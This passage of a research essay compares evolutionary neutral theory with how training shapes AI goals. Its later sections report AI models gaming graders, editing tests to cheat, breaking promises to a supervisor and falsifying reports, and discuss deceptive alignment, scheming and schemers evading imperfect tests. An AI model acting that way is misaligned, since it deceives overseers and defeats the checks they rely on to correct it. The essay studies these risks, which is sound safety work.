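The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that chance plays a major role in molecular evolution. *The neutral theory of molecular evolution* (Kimura, 1991) holds that the overwhelming majority of molecular changes come from the random spread of selectively equivalent mutations. Kimura accepted that selection removes many harmful mutations and that useful ones sometimes spread.

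Unlike a plausible story, the theory makes numerical predictions. A population of N animals carries 2N copies of each gene. If mutations arise at a rate of μ per copy, each generation produces 2Nμ new ones. A neutral mutation has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually replacing all the other versions. The expected number of replacements per generation is therefore

2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ,

whatever the size of the population.

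Kimura's theory concerns differences between species and between individuals. The closest claim about networks would be that most differences between replicate runs don't affect loss or reward. AlphaZero's runs are consistent with this, since they differed in their replies to the Ruy Lopez but agreed on many things that mattered more for winning.

The reverse inference, that a habit found in every run was selected for, is less safe. Biologists treat a stretch of DNA that stays the same across species as probably important, a link that *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* credits to Kimura. This works for DNA because mutations gradually alter whatever selection does not protect. Training has no comparable process, so a useless habit could appear in every run just because the pretrained model had it.

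Eugene Koonin, a biologist at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, goes further in *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016). He argues that biologists should first assume that a feature persists by chance because it is not harmful enough for selection to remove, and should call it an adaptation only after evidence has refuted that assumption.

Koonin's reason is that selection is often too weak to matter. Let s be the proportional effect of a mutation on reproduction and Nₑ the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. Selection determines the mutation's fate if the magnitude of Nₑs is much greater than 1, and chance does if it is below 1. Bacteria have effective populations of around a billion, so selection acts on even tiny effects. Many animals have effective populations of 10,000 to 100,000, and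 selection cannot reliably act on an effect smaller than about one part in 10,000.

This could explain why animals have so much DNA with no apparent use. In 2012, the ENCODE project announced that 80% of the human genome was functional. Koonin cites estimates that selection preserves 6% to 9% of the DNA in mammals, and puts the functional share at no more than 10%. If Koonin is right, assuming that every stretch of DNA has a purpose could waste years of research.

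In genomics, the presumption of chance rests on evidence. If at most a tenth of mammalian DNA is under selection, an unexamined stretch probably isn't. Nobody has a comparable figure for the behaviors of trained networks. We can borrow Koonin's method of comparing the strength of selection with the strength of the noise, but we can't assume the comparison will give the same answer for networks.

Koonin also reports that a prediction failed: strong selection should strip bacteria of dispensable genes, but bacteria under stronger selection have more genes. Koonin keeps the core theory and revises an assumption, because newly acquired genes turn out to be useful on average. This resembles swapping one story for another, which Gould and Lewontin criticized, but the new explanation comes from a mathematical model that researchers compared with real genome sizes.

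### How small an advantage can training detect?

The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein objected to treating neutrality as the null hypothesis for visible traits in the comments on biochemist Larry Moran's blog post *Why are most biologists adaptationists?* (Sandwalk, 2017). In a population of a million, a variant escapes selection only if its advantage or disadvantage is below about one part in a million. Felsenstein could not imagine a noticeable difference in body form having so small an effect on fitness. He found neutrality plausible for a single-letter change in DNA far from any gene, but highly implausible for visible traits.

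Moran replied that tongue rolling, earlobe shape and baldness probably make little difference to how many children people have, and that ancient human populations were much smaller than a million. Felsenstein agreed about the population, which he put at an effective size of 10,000, but suggested that selection for other features of the tongue had carried tongue rolling along. He also warned that a study may fail to detect an advantage that is still large enough to affect which variant wins. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, how much neutral evolution affects visible traits is still poorly understood.

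A rough calculation gives a similar threshold for reinforcement learning. Suppose two behaviors start out equally common and training samples S responses in total. Training then in effect compares S/2 attempts at each. If the reward for one attempt has variance v, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of

√(v/(S/2) + v/(S/2)) = 2√(v/S).

Noise will usually outweigh an advantage well below this threshold, but not one well above it. For behaviors that succeed about 90% of the time, v is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a run with 64,000 responses would have a threshold of about 0.24 percentage points. This estimate assumes small updates and leaves out the growth of early leads, which would give luck more influence.

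A developer could easily overlook an advantage of that size. If each behavior is tested 1,000 times, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a one-point advantage would be hard to detect even though it is four times the threshold for training. Felsenstein's warning therefore applies to any behavior that appears in training, and finding no difference in reward does not rule out selection.

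His main objection is weaker for choices that never arose in training. Thrushes can see a snail's shell every day, but the maze agents never had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem while they were learning. If two motives produce the same outputs on every training input, neither has an advantage in reward, however long training lasts.

His point about tongue rolling still applies. If training favored one color channel, an agent's choice between the gem and the red line could be a side effect, even if training never selected for that choice directly.

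### Slightly harmful changes

Tomoko Ohta extended Kimura's theory to mutations with small effects, most of them slightly harmful. In this "nearly neutral" theory, selection removes such mutations from large populations but often fails to remove them from small ones. *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* explains that the smaller the population, the more mutations selection acts on only weakly.

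This is more realistic than treating every mutation as either neutral or clearly harmful, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its predictions depend on how many mutations have effects of each size and on how large past populations were. Other processes can also hide the expected pattern. In birds, these include biased gene conversion, a bias in DNA repair that tends to replace the letters A and T with G and C. Variants with G or C can therefore spread even if they don't benefit the animal. This is a biological example of shared bias, since it pushes many populations in the same direction without selection.

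A nearly neutral theory of training would predict that habits earning slightly less reward survive more often in short runs with few samples than in long runs. Testing this would require good estimates of small differences in reward and knowledge of the biases that runs share, since a habit that is already very likely in the starting model could survive long runs too.

### A default is not a discovery

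In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, Kern and Hahn stress that the neutral theory is a positive claim as well as a null hypothesis. It holds that most differences between species are neutral and that variation within species mainly reflects a balance between mutation and drift. They argue that genome data have refuted the theory.

Part of their evidence comes from the McDonald–Kreitman test, which uses "silent" mutations, those that change a gene without changing the protein it encodes, as a baseline. Suppose a species has 100 silent variants and 20 that alter proteins. If its differences from a related species are also neutral, they should show the same five-to-one ratio. If there are instead 100 silent differences and 40 that alter proteins, that is about 20 more protein changes than neutrality predicts, and biologists attribute the excess to selection. Using this test,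 they have attributed about half of all protein changes in fruit flies to selection. In humans, the overall estimate was zero, but researchers later found widespread selection in genes that interact with pathogens.

Kern and Hahn also note that variation is lower in parts of the genome where chromosomes exchange DNA less often. Selection on one gene affects its neighbors more strongly in these regions. But in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*, a review of the dispute, de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues class this as an invalid argument against the neutral theory, because neutralists agree that selection removes harmful mutations, which also removes variation nearby. More generally, de Jong and colleagues find that many tests either refute only strict neutrality, which neutralists do not believe in, or concern results that both theories predict.

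Researchers who presume chance until selection is shown risk gradually coming to believe that a trained network's habits are accidents. If nobody has shown that training favored a hundred different habits, that doesn't mean they arose by chance. Kern and Hahn point out that if biologists used selection rather than chance as the null hypothesis, a failure to reject it would obviously not be evidence for selection.

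They also warn against "nonadaptive storytelling", in which a detailed enough account of how a population grew, shrank and migrated can explain away every sign of selection. Random seeds can be misused in the same way. If someone attributes any disagreement between runs to chance and any agreement to shared bias, no result would count as evidence of selection.

A baseline like the one silent mutations provide in biology would help distinguish chance from selection. If the choice of quotation marks could not affect reward in a coding task, its changes during training would show how far a habit can move without direct selection. If ten runs ended up with a mixture of quotation styles but all moved toward the same questionable shortcut, chance would be a poor explanation of the shortcut, though a shared bias could still explain it.

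### What makes a hypothesis a null

In a drug trial, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo. The null hypothesis is that any difference between the groups comes from ordinary variation between patients, which the researchers measure within each group. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, argue that the rule of rejecting the null first gets its justification from this setting. The null describes noise that everyone agrees is present and whose size researchers can estimate. If they can't reject it, they usually conclude that the trial found no evidence about the drug, not that they have discovered why the patients differed.

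Bausman and Halina contrast this with what they call a "pseudo-null". Their main example is Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory in ecology, which explains how common each species is by assuming that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing, dying and migrating. Hubbell argued that when this theory fits the data, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who thinks differences between species matter. But his theory is a rival explanation of the pattern, not a measurement of noise. The ecologists Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala built a model with strong selection that is mathematically equivalent to the neutral one, so a good fit cannot favor either.

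Simplicity does not settle whether chance should be presumed, either. Hubbell's theory leaves out selection but has three adjustable parameters, while an older model based on selection has two. Statistical methods that favor simpler models measure simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, not the number of causes.

The spread across seeds meets this standard when a developer compares two training recipes. The claim that a network's goal arose by chance is closer to Hubbell's theory, since it is one explanation among several and calling it the null does not make it more probable.

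Bausman and Halina also distinguish two uses for a model that leaves out a process. A null model tests whether the process is needed, while a baseline model measures how much it adds to others already at work. Suppose 60 of 100 robots trained with a lamp that always works head for the wall, compared with 85 of 100 trained with a lamp that sometimes fails. The gap is about four standard errors, so the failures probably mattered. If the other influences are the same in both sets, the failures added about 25 percentage points.

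The 60 robots are the baseline, and their preference may reflect shared bias as well as chance. If the count had been 60 in both sets, the developer would have no evidence that the failures mattered, but would still not know why those robots preferred the wall.

Researchers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of modern hypothesis testing, compared this to deciding how many judges must agree to convict a prisoner. That number depends on whether convicting an innocent person would do more harm than acquitting a guilty one. By convention, researchers allow a 5% risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis and often a 20% risk of keeping a false one, but neither figure is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

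### Which traits need which explanation

Selection is the obvious explanation for behavior that training scored. If the reward counted deliveries and a robot got better at delivering, selection explains the improvement without more training runs. But this explanation covers only what the reward measured, so it does not show that training favored every habit the robot uses to deliver.

Complex skills also point to selection, even if the network later uses them for something else, because chance is very unlikely to produce many parts that work together to achieve something difficult. An agent that has to pick the right one of four moves 20 times in a row would succeed by luck about once in a trillion attempts. Complexity alone is weaker evidence. Koonin describes how two copies of a gene can each lose a different part of the original gene's function, so that the organism comes to need both.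 The cell becomes more complicated without working any better.

A skill can still leave the goal unexplained. Running right and seeking the coin, for example, took much the same ability.

The case against selection is strongest when the options earned the same reward, especially if the network never faced the choice during training. Selection could then explain the choice only indirectly, for example if the chosen option came with something else that did earn reward. Unless someone can show an indirect effect of this kind, it is reasonable to presume that selection was not the cause. The cause could still be either chance or a shared bias, since a training recipe that allows several solutions may still favor one of them.

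### Three policies for the burden of proof

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, observes that the debate in biology mixes three positions. The first is that selection is very common, the second is that it answers the most important questions, and the third is that looking for adaptations is the best way to do research. The third can be right even if many traits turn out not to be adaptations, because an assumption can guide research well without being generally true.

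Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, defends presuming selection, largely because he thought biologists could probably never prove that a trait arose by chance but could show that selection would favor it. He therefore thought they should try selective explanations first and tentatively attribute only what remains to chance. In Mayr's view, replacing a failed hypothesis with another is normal in science. Asking what organs are for has also been very productive. For example, asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of blood.

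Mayr also proposed a way to test such explanations. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of mammal often evolve similar bristles, which suggests that the bristles suit the host's hair. Similarly, if networks with very different designs learned the same behavior from the same reward, a bias in any one design would be a poor explanation.

The best reply is that developers can often test for chance in networks, for example by retraining small ones and seeing whether the outcome changes. In Hanabi, the colors are symmetric, so the rules cannot favor either of two mirror-image conventions. Mayr's difficulty remains for a large model with only one run, but a developer can always try another adaptive story and so may never reach the point of admitting chance.

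Presuming chance forces people to look for evidence, and it works well when training runs are cheap. Suppose a network has some trait and the developer trains four more networks. If chance produces the trait in half of runs, all four will have it about 6% of the time. If selection produces it in 95% of runs, all four will have it 81% of the time. A developer who rejects chance only when all four have the trait would therefore wrongly reject it in about 6% of cases where chance is responsible, and wrongly keep it in 19% of cases where selection is. These rates are close to the usual standards of 5% and 20%.

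If a developer has only one network, the presumption of chance alone would lead them to call every trait an accident, including those that training strongly favored. Even when several runs agree and the developer rejects chance, a bias shared by the runs could still explain the trait.

The remaining policy is to presume neither explanation and use the law of likelihood to compare how probable each makes the evidence. Bausman and Halina likewise want rival hypotheses treated equally unless someone gives a good reason to favor one. The table shows how the three policies would apply to a trait, again with rates of 95% for selection, 90% for shared bias and 50% for a coin flip. The odds in the last row include the original network.

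| Policy | One network | Four more runs, all with the trait | Four more runs, two with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume chance | Chance | Not a coin flip | Chance |
| Presume selection | Selection | Selection | Selection, until other adaptive stories also fail |
| Presume neither | 1.9 to 1 for selection over a coin flip | 25 to 1 for selection over a coin flip, but only 1.3 to 1 over shared bias | 15 to 1 for a coin flip over selection |

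The main objection to comparing likelihoods is that they are usually guesses. Nobody knows how often selection would give a large language model a particular motive. With only one training run, the comparison may come out close to even odds, and a developer who still has to decide whether to release the model can at least fall back on a default.

Still, a developer can act without knowing whether chance or selection explains a habit. If the habit is dangerous, the developer can correct the reward and train with several new seeds, since either might remove it. Neyman and Pearson's question about which mistake would do more harm can guide that decision, but it gives no reason to think the less harmful mistake is also less likely.

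Comparing likelihoods is therefore the best general policy, as long as the starting odds depend on the kind of trait. The odds should strongly favor selection if the trait is a scored behavior or a complex skill, and should favor shared bias and chance over direct selection if it is a choice that never came up in training. A presumption of chance is mainly useful as a rule for experiments, when someone is able and willing to repeat the training run.

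## What happens to arguments that training favors a particular goal?

Many predictions about the goals of future AI systems are adaptive stories. One is that training will produce a system that wants reward, because wanting reward earns reward. Another is that training will produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because pretending well also earns reward. If the two systems would behave identically in training, reward cannot favor either one, so each story also depends on shared bias or chance.

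### Two routes to a deceptive model

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that training will by default produce deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. He assumes that training is demanding enough for every successful model to understand fully what its developers want. Such a model might share their goals, want to find out what they want and do it, or be deceptively aligned. All three kinds of model would behave the same in training.

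Which kind of model emerges may depend on path dependence, the degree to which small changes during training alter how the finished network generalizes. If path dependence is high, runs can end in very different places, and Hubinger asks how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, a model has rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as running right when the goal is to reach the coin. Perfecting these takes many small corrections. Learning to defer to the developers' wishes also takes many, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees still has to learn what a mother is.

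Training might make a model deceptive in only one short step, by turning a rough proxy for the intended goal into a long-term goal. A model that understands its situation can then work out that it should behave well for now, and its score immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows.

This argument explains why training would favor pretending, but not why the model would have one hidden goal rather than another. A pretender that wants gold coins scores exactly as well as one that wants paperclips, so training no longer favors changing the model's goal. Hubinger expects the goal to be whatever stand-in for the intended goal the model happened to pick up early on. The goal would then be a matter of chance, and a new seed might give the developer another deceptive model with a different goal.

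Nobody has measured whether the step to deception is shorter. Hubinger also compares only one route to each kind of model and acknowledges that a full analysis would add up the probabilities of all the routes.

If path dependence is low, runs converge on similar simple solutions regardless of what happens early in training. Hubinger thinks this also favors deception, because a model that shares a complicated goal must store that goal in its weights, while a deceptive model can store any simple long-term goal and work out the desired behavior as it runs. This extra reasoning makes the deceptive model slower, so a bias toward fast solutions would make deception less likely. Hubinger doubts that this bias is strong enough, since the smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to generalize badly.

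Here the argument relies on shared bias. Every seed would produce a deceptive model, although it earns no more reward than the other kinds.

Hubinger measures such a bias in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A bias of 10 bits toward deception would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a good model. Hubinger thinks developers might overcome those odds, perhaps by training many models. A bias of 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different way of training. Hubinger does not know which figure is closer to the truth.

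### Do training runs converge?

Hubinger cites the BERT copies as evidence for high path dependence. He also cites the common experience that the same reinforcement learning setup sometimes works and sometimes fails, though failing to learn is not the same as learning a different goal. His evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network makes little progress on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then learns an exact general method.

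Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) give more detailed evidence for convergence in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compared ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a procedure that repeatedly draws random weights, with no path from one draw to the next, and keeps only those that fit every training example. Running this procedure would take impossibly long, so they estimated its results with a mathematical approximation for very wide networks.

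In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images, then recorded each network's answers on 100 other images. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers, a few tens accounted for 90% of the outcomes in a million training runs. The same sets dominated under random sampling, usually with probabilities within a factor of ten of those under SGD. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Similar patterns appeared with pictures of clothing, movie reviews and several variants of SGD.

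The results suggest that the path training takes has little effect on the odds of each outcome, at least in these small networks. But different runs could still reach different outcomes. Suppose 60% of the weight settings that fit the data led to one goal and 40% to another. If training picked one of these settings at random, each with equal chance, about 60% of seeds would produce the first goal and 40% the second.

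The test images were also the same kind as the training images. Two networks that agreed on all 100 counted as identical, even if they would have behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Such a test would have missed most of the differences between the BERT copies.

Later work allows a larger role for chance events early in training. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, and finds that SGD approximates a modified form of Bayesian sampling, limited by which solutions are accessible nearby. If so, a chance event early in training could determine which solutions a run can still reach, even if training samples fairly among those.

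Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but said the truth could lie between low and high. Some traits may also be more path-dependent than others, as they were in the BERT copies and the maze agents.

### Where selection predicts a direction, and where motives tie

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the behavioral selection model to three kinds of motive. Each could come close to maximum fitness, meaning that training and developers would keep the behavior it leads to.

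| Kind of motive | Why it does well in training | What might favor or disfavor it besides reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The model wants reward, or something else closely tied to being kept | One simple goal covers every situation |
| Scheming | The model wants something it can get only if developers keep it | Many different goals would work, but the model needs extra reasoning |
| A patchwork of narrower motives | Each motive earns reward in some situations | The patchwork may not cover new situations |

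Selection has a clearly predictable effect when the reward is flawed. Suppose 2% of the coding tasks in training have faulty tests that pass only wrong answers. A model whose goal is to pass tests can score up to two percentage points higher than one whose goal is to write correct code. For a run with 64,000 sampled responses and success rates near 90%, that advantage is about eight times the threshold below which noise usually outweighs it. Training should therefore favor the first model, if it produces the wrong answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

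Selection says much less about which kind of fitness-seeker will emerge. One kind wants the total reward for the whole task, or episode. Another wants the "return" that training credits to its current action,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two motives lead to the same actions, and training cannot favor either.

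Discounting can break this tie between a motive for return and a motive for total reward. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a model can take a reward of 1 now or 1.2 ten steps later. The later reward adds only 1.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.42, to the return, so training reinforces taking the 1. A model motivated by total reward would wait for the 1.2, so the motive for return fits training better. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether selection favors one motive or chance and bias decide between them.

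Developers' tests can also decide between goals that training favors equally. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that offers a model real control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer, revealing its motive, while one that cares about being deployed would decline. If developers discard the models that accept, they select for motives that are harder to notice.

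Whether training produces a fitness-seeker or a schemer is harder to predict. A schemer needs to know that it should seek reward only while that serves its long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that if seeking reward never conflicts with that goal in training, the unused reasoning might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. Hubinger's argument about simple goals favors schemers instead. Both arguments concern biases shared across training runs, and nobody knows which bias is stronger. If the biases nearly cancel, an early lead could decide the outcome, as in the toy model of tied motives.

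### What happened during OpenAI's o3 training

The strongest argument that training selects for a particular goal is based on the variety of tasks in modern training. A habit such as favoring one kind of answer raises a model's score on some tasks, but working out what the grader rewards raises it on nearly all of them. (The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.) In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore expected reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

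The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, could not simply tell a model what the grader wanted, because capable models may recognize such a statement as a test. Instead, they fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. For another copy, the preferences were reversed. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is a style, the measure is

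rate of f when G prefers f and D does not − rate of f when D prefers f and G does not.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The contrast is necessary because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The gap usually showed which party a model was trained to please, whether that was the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

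Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

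Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
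| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the supposed reward multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. The adaptive story predicts a change in this direction, and Højmark and colleagues found that greater ability or longer reasoning did not adequately explain the overall trend.

They acknowledge, however, that all four versions come from one run. The error bars cover noise in the sampled answers, not variation between runs, so the results cannot show how often a new seed would produce the same trend.

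Two models that Redwood Research had trained separately add some support. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for one of them, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points compared with 2. In all, three models became more reward-seeking. If each had been equally likely to become more or less reward-seeking, all three would have become more so one time in eight. Højmark and colleagues chose the two cheating models because they cheated, so the results are better evidence of the link between cheating and reward-seeking than of how often training leads to either.

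The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks reward to protect another goal, because both would change their behavior when the grader's preferences changed. The o3 results are therefore evidence against the hope that training produces a model that does what its developers intend, but they don't show whether training is more likely to produce a fitness-seeker or a schemer.

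### How many goals fit the training data?

Some writers try to break that tie by counting possible goals. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith argues that a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, that the many ways to end up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

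Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function could give any of 19,999 answers to each. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples get almost every other problem wrong, yet the network learned to add.

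Mingard and colleagues' digit experiment shows that counting possible outcomes can badly mispredict what training produces. More than half of the possible sets of answers contain 47 to 53 errors in 100, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer, yet the trained networks averaged about two errors. Networks can also reach bad solutions, so inaccessibility does not explain this result. Belrose and Pope cite experiments that deliberately produced networks with near-perfect training scores but no better than random accuracy on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those of good networks.

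The underlying problem is the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until you specify how to draw the line. It is 1/3 if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random within the circle.

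The probability that training produces a schemer is the number of scheming goals multiplied by their average probability. Suppose training could produce any of 1,000 scheming goals or one helpful goal. If all of them are equally likely, a schemer is almost certain. If the helpful goal is 10,000 times as likely as each scheming goal, the chance of a schemer is about 9%, even though the number of scheming goals is the same.

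Defenders of the argument, including several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, say that a good count should favor simpler solutions. A simple solution leaves many of a network's weights free to vary, so more weight settings produce it. This explains why networks learn to add. It could also favor schemers, if "pursue some long-term goal" takes less to specify than "be helpful". Mingard and colleagues' results strengthen this reply, because if training roughly samples weight settings, then weight settings are the right things to count.

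The defenders can also argue that scheming is harder to detect than a failure to generalize. A network that has merely memorized its examples will fail on new ones, so developers can see that such memorization is rare. A schemer would answer the new examples correctly, so the success of neural networks on ordinary tests is weak evidence that they are not schemers. Moving the coin in a few levels helped in the coin game, but developers cannot easily add training examples on which a schemer would behave differently.

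Belrose and Pope respond that the defenders imagine a network with a slot that can hold any goal. They think this design would be wasteful, and that a network's goals are only a way of describing its many learned habits. They also argue that scheming requires behavior to change suddenly in response to subtle cues, while networks tend to learn functions that change gradually. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

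Belrose and Pope are right that we can't conclude anything from the number of goals until we know how training samples among them. But their estimate depends on the same missing information. Nobody has measured what share of the weight settings that fit a large model's training would make it a schemer, so the evidence supports neither their 0.1% nor near-certainty that a model will scheme.

### Why accidental goals are still dangerous

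If a model's goal is largely an accident, training can't be expected to produce any particular bad goal. There is still a risk, because people will use a particular model, not the average of many runs. Suppose one run in 100 produces a dangerous goal. A developer who trains ten models and studies them perfectly has about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous goals. If developers then release 50 independently trained models, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 40%. Every copy of a dangerous model has the same weights and so the same goal.

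A dangerous goal that arises rarely and by chance is in some ways harder to deal with than one that training strongly favors. If training produced a dangerous goal in 95% of runs, small trials would probably reveal it, as long as the goal showed in tests and arose in small models. The developer could then correct the reward. If the reward favors neither the good goal nor the bad one, the developer may find nothing in it to correct.

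One advantage of contingency is that a developer may need to try only a few seeds to get a good model. If 30% of runs turned out well, ten runs would include at least one good model 97% of the time, though the developer would still need a way to recognize it.

An imperfect test can help while making the remaining problem harder to see. Suppose that of 100 models, ten have the intended goal, 85 openly seek reward and five are schemers that hide their goals. A test that catches all 85 reward-seekers raises the chance of picking a model with the intended goal from 10% to 67%. But it also raises the chance of picking a schemer from 5% to 33%, and the developer would have no failed test as evidence of the problem. Redwood Research expects competition to add to the danger, because a developer whose models keep failing must deploy one anyway, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind.
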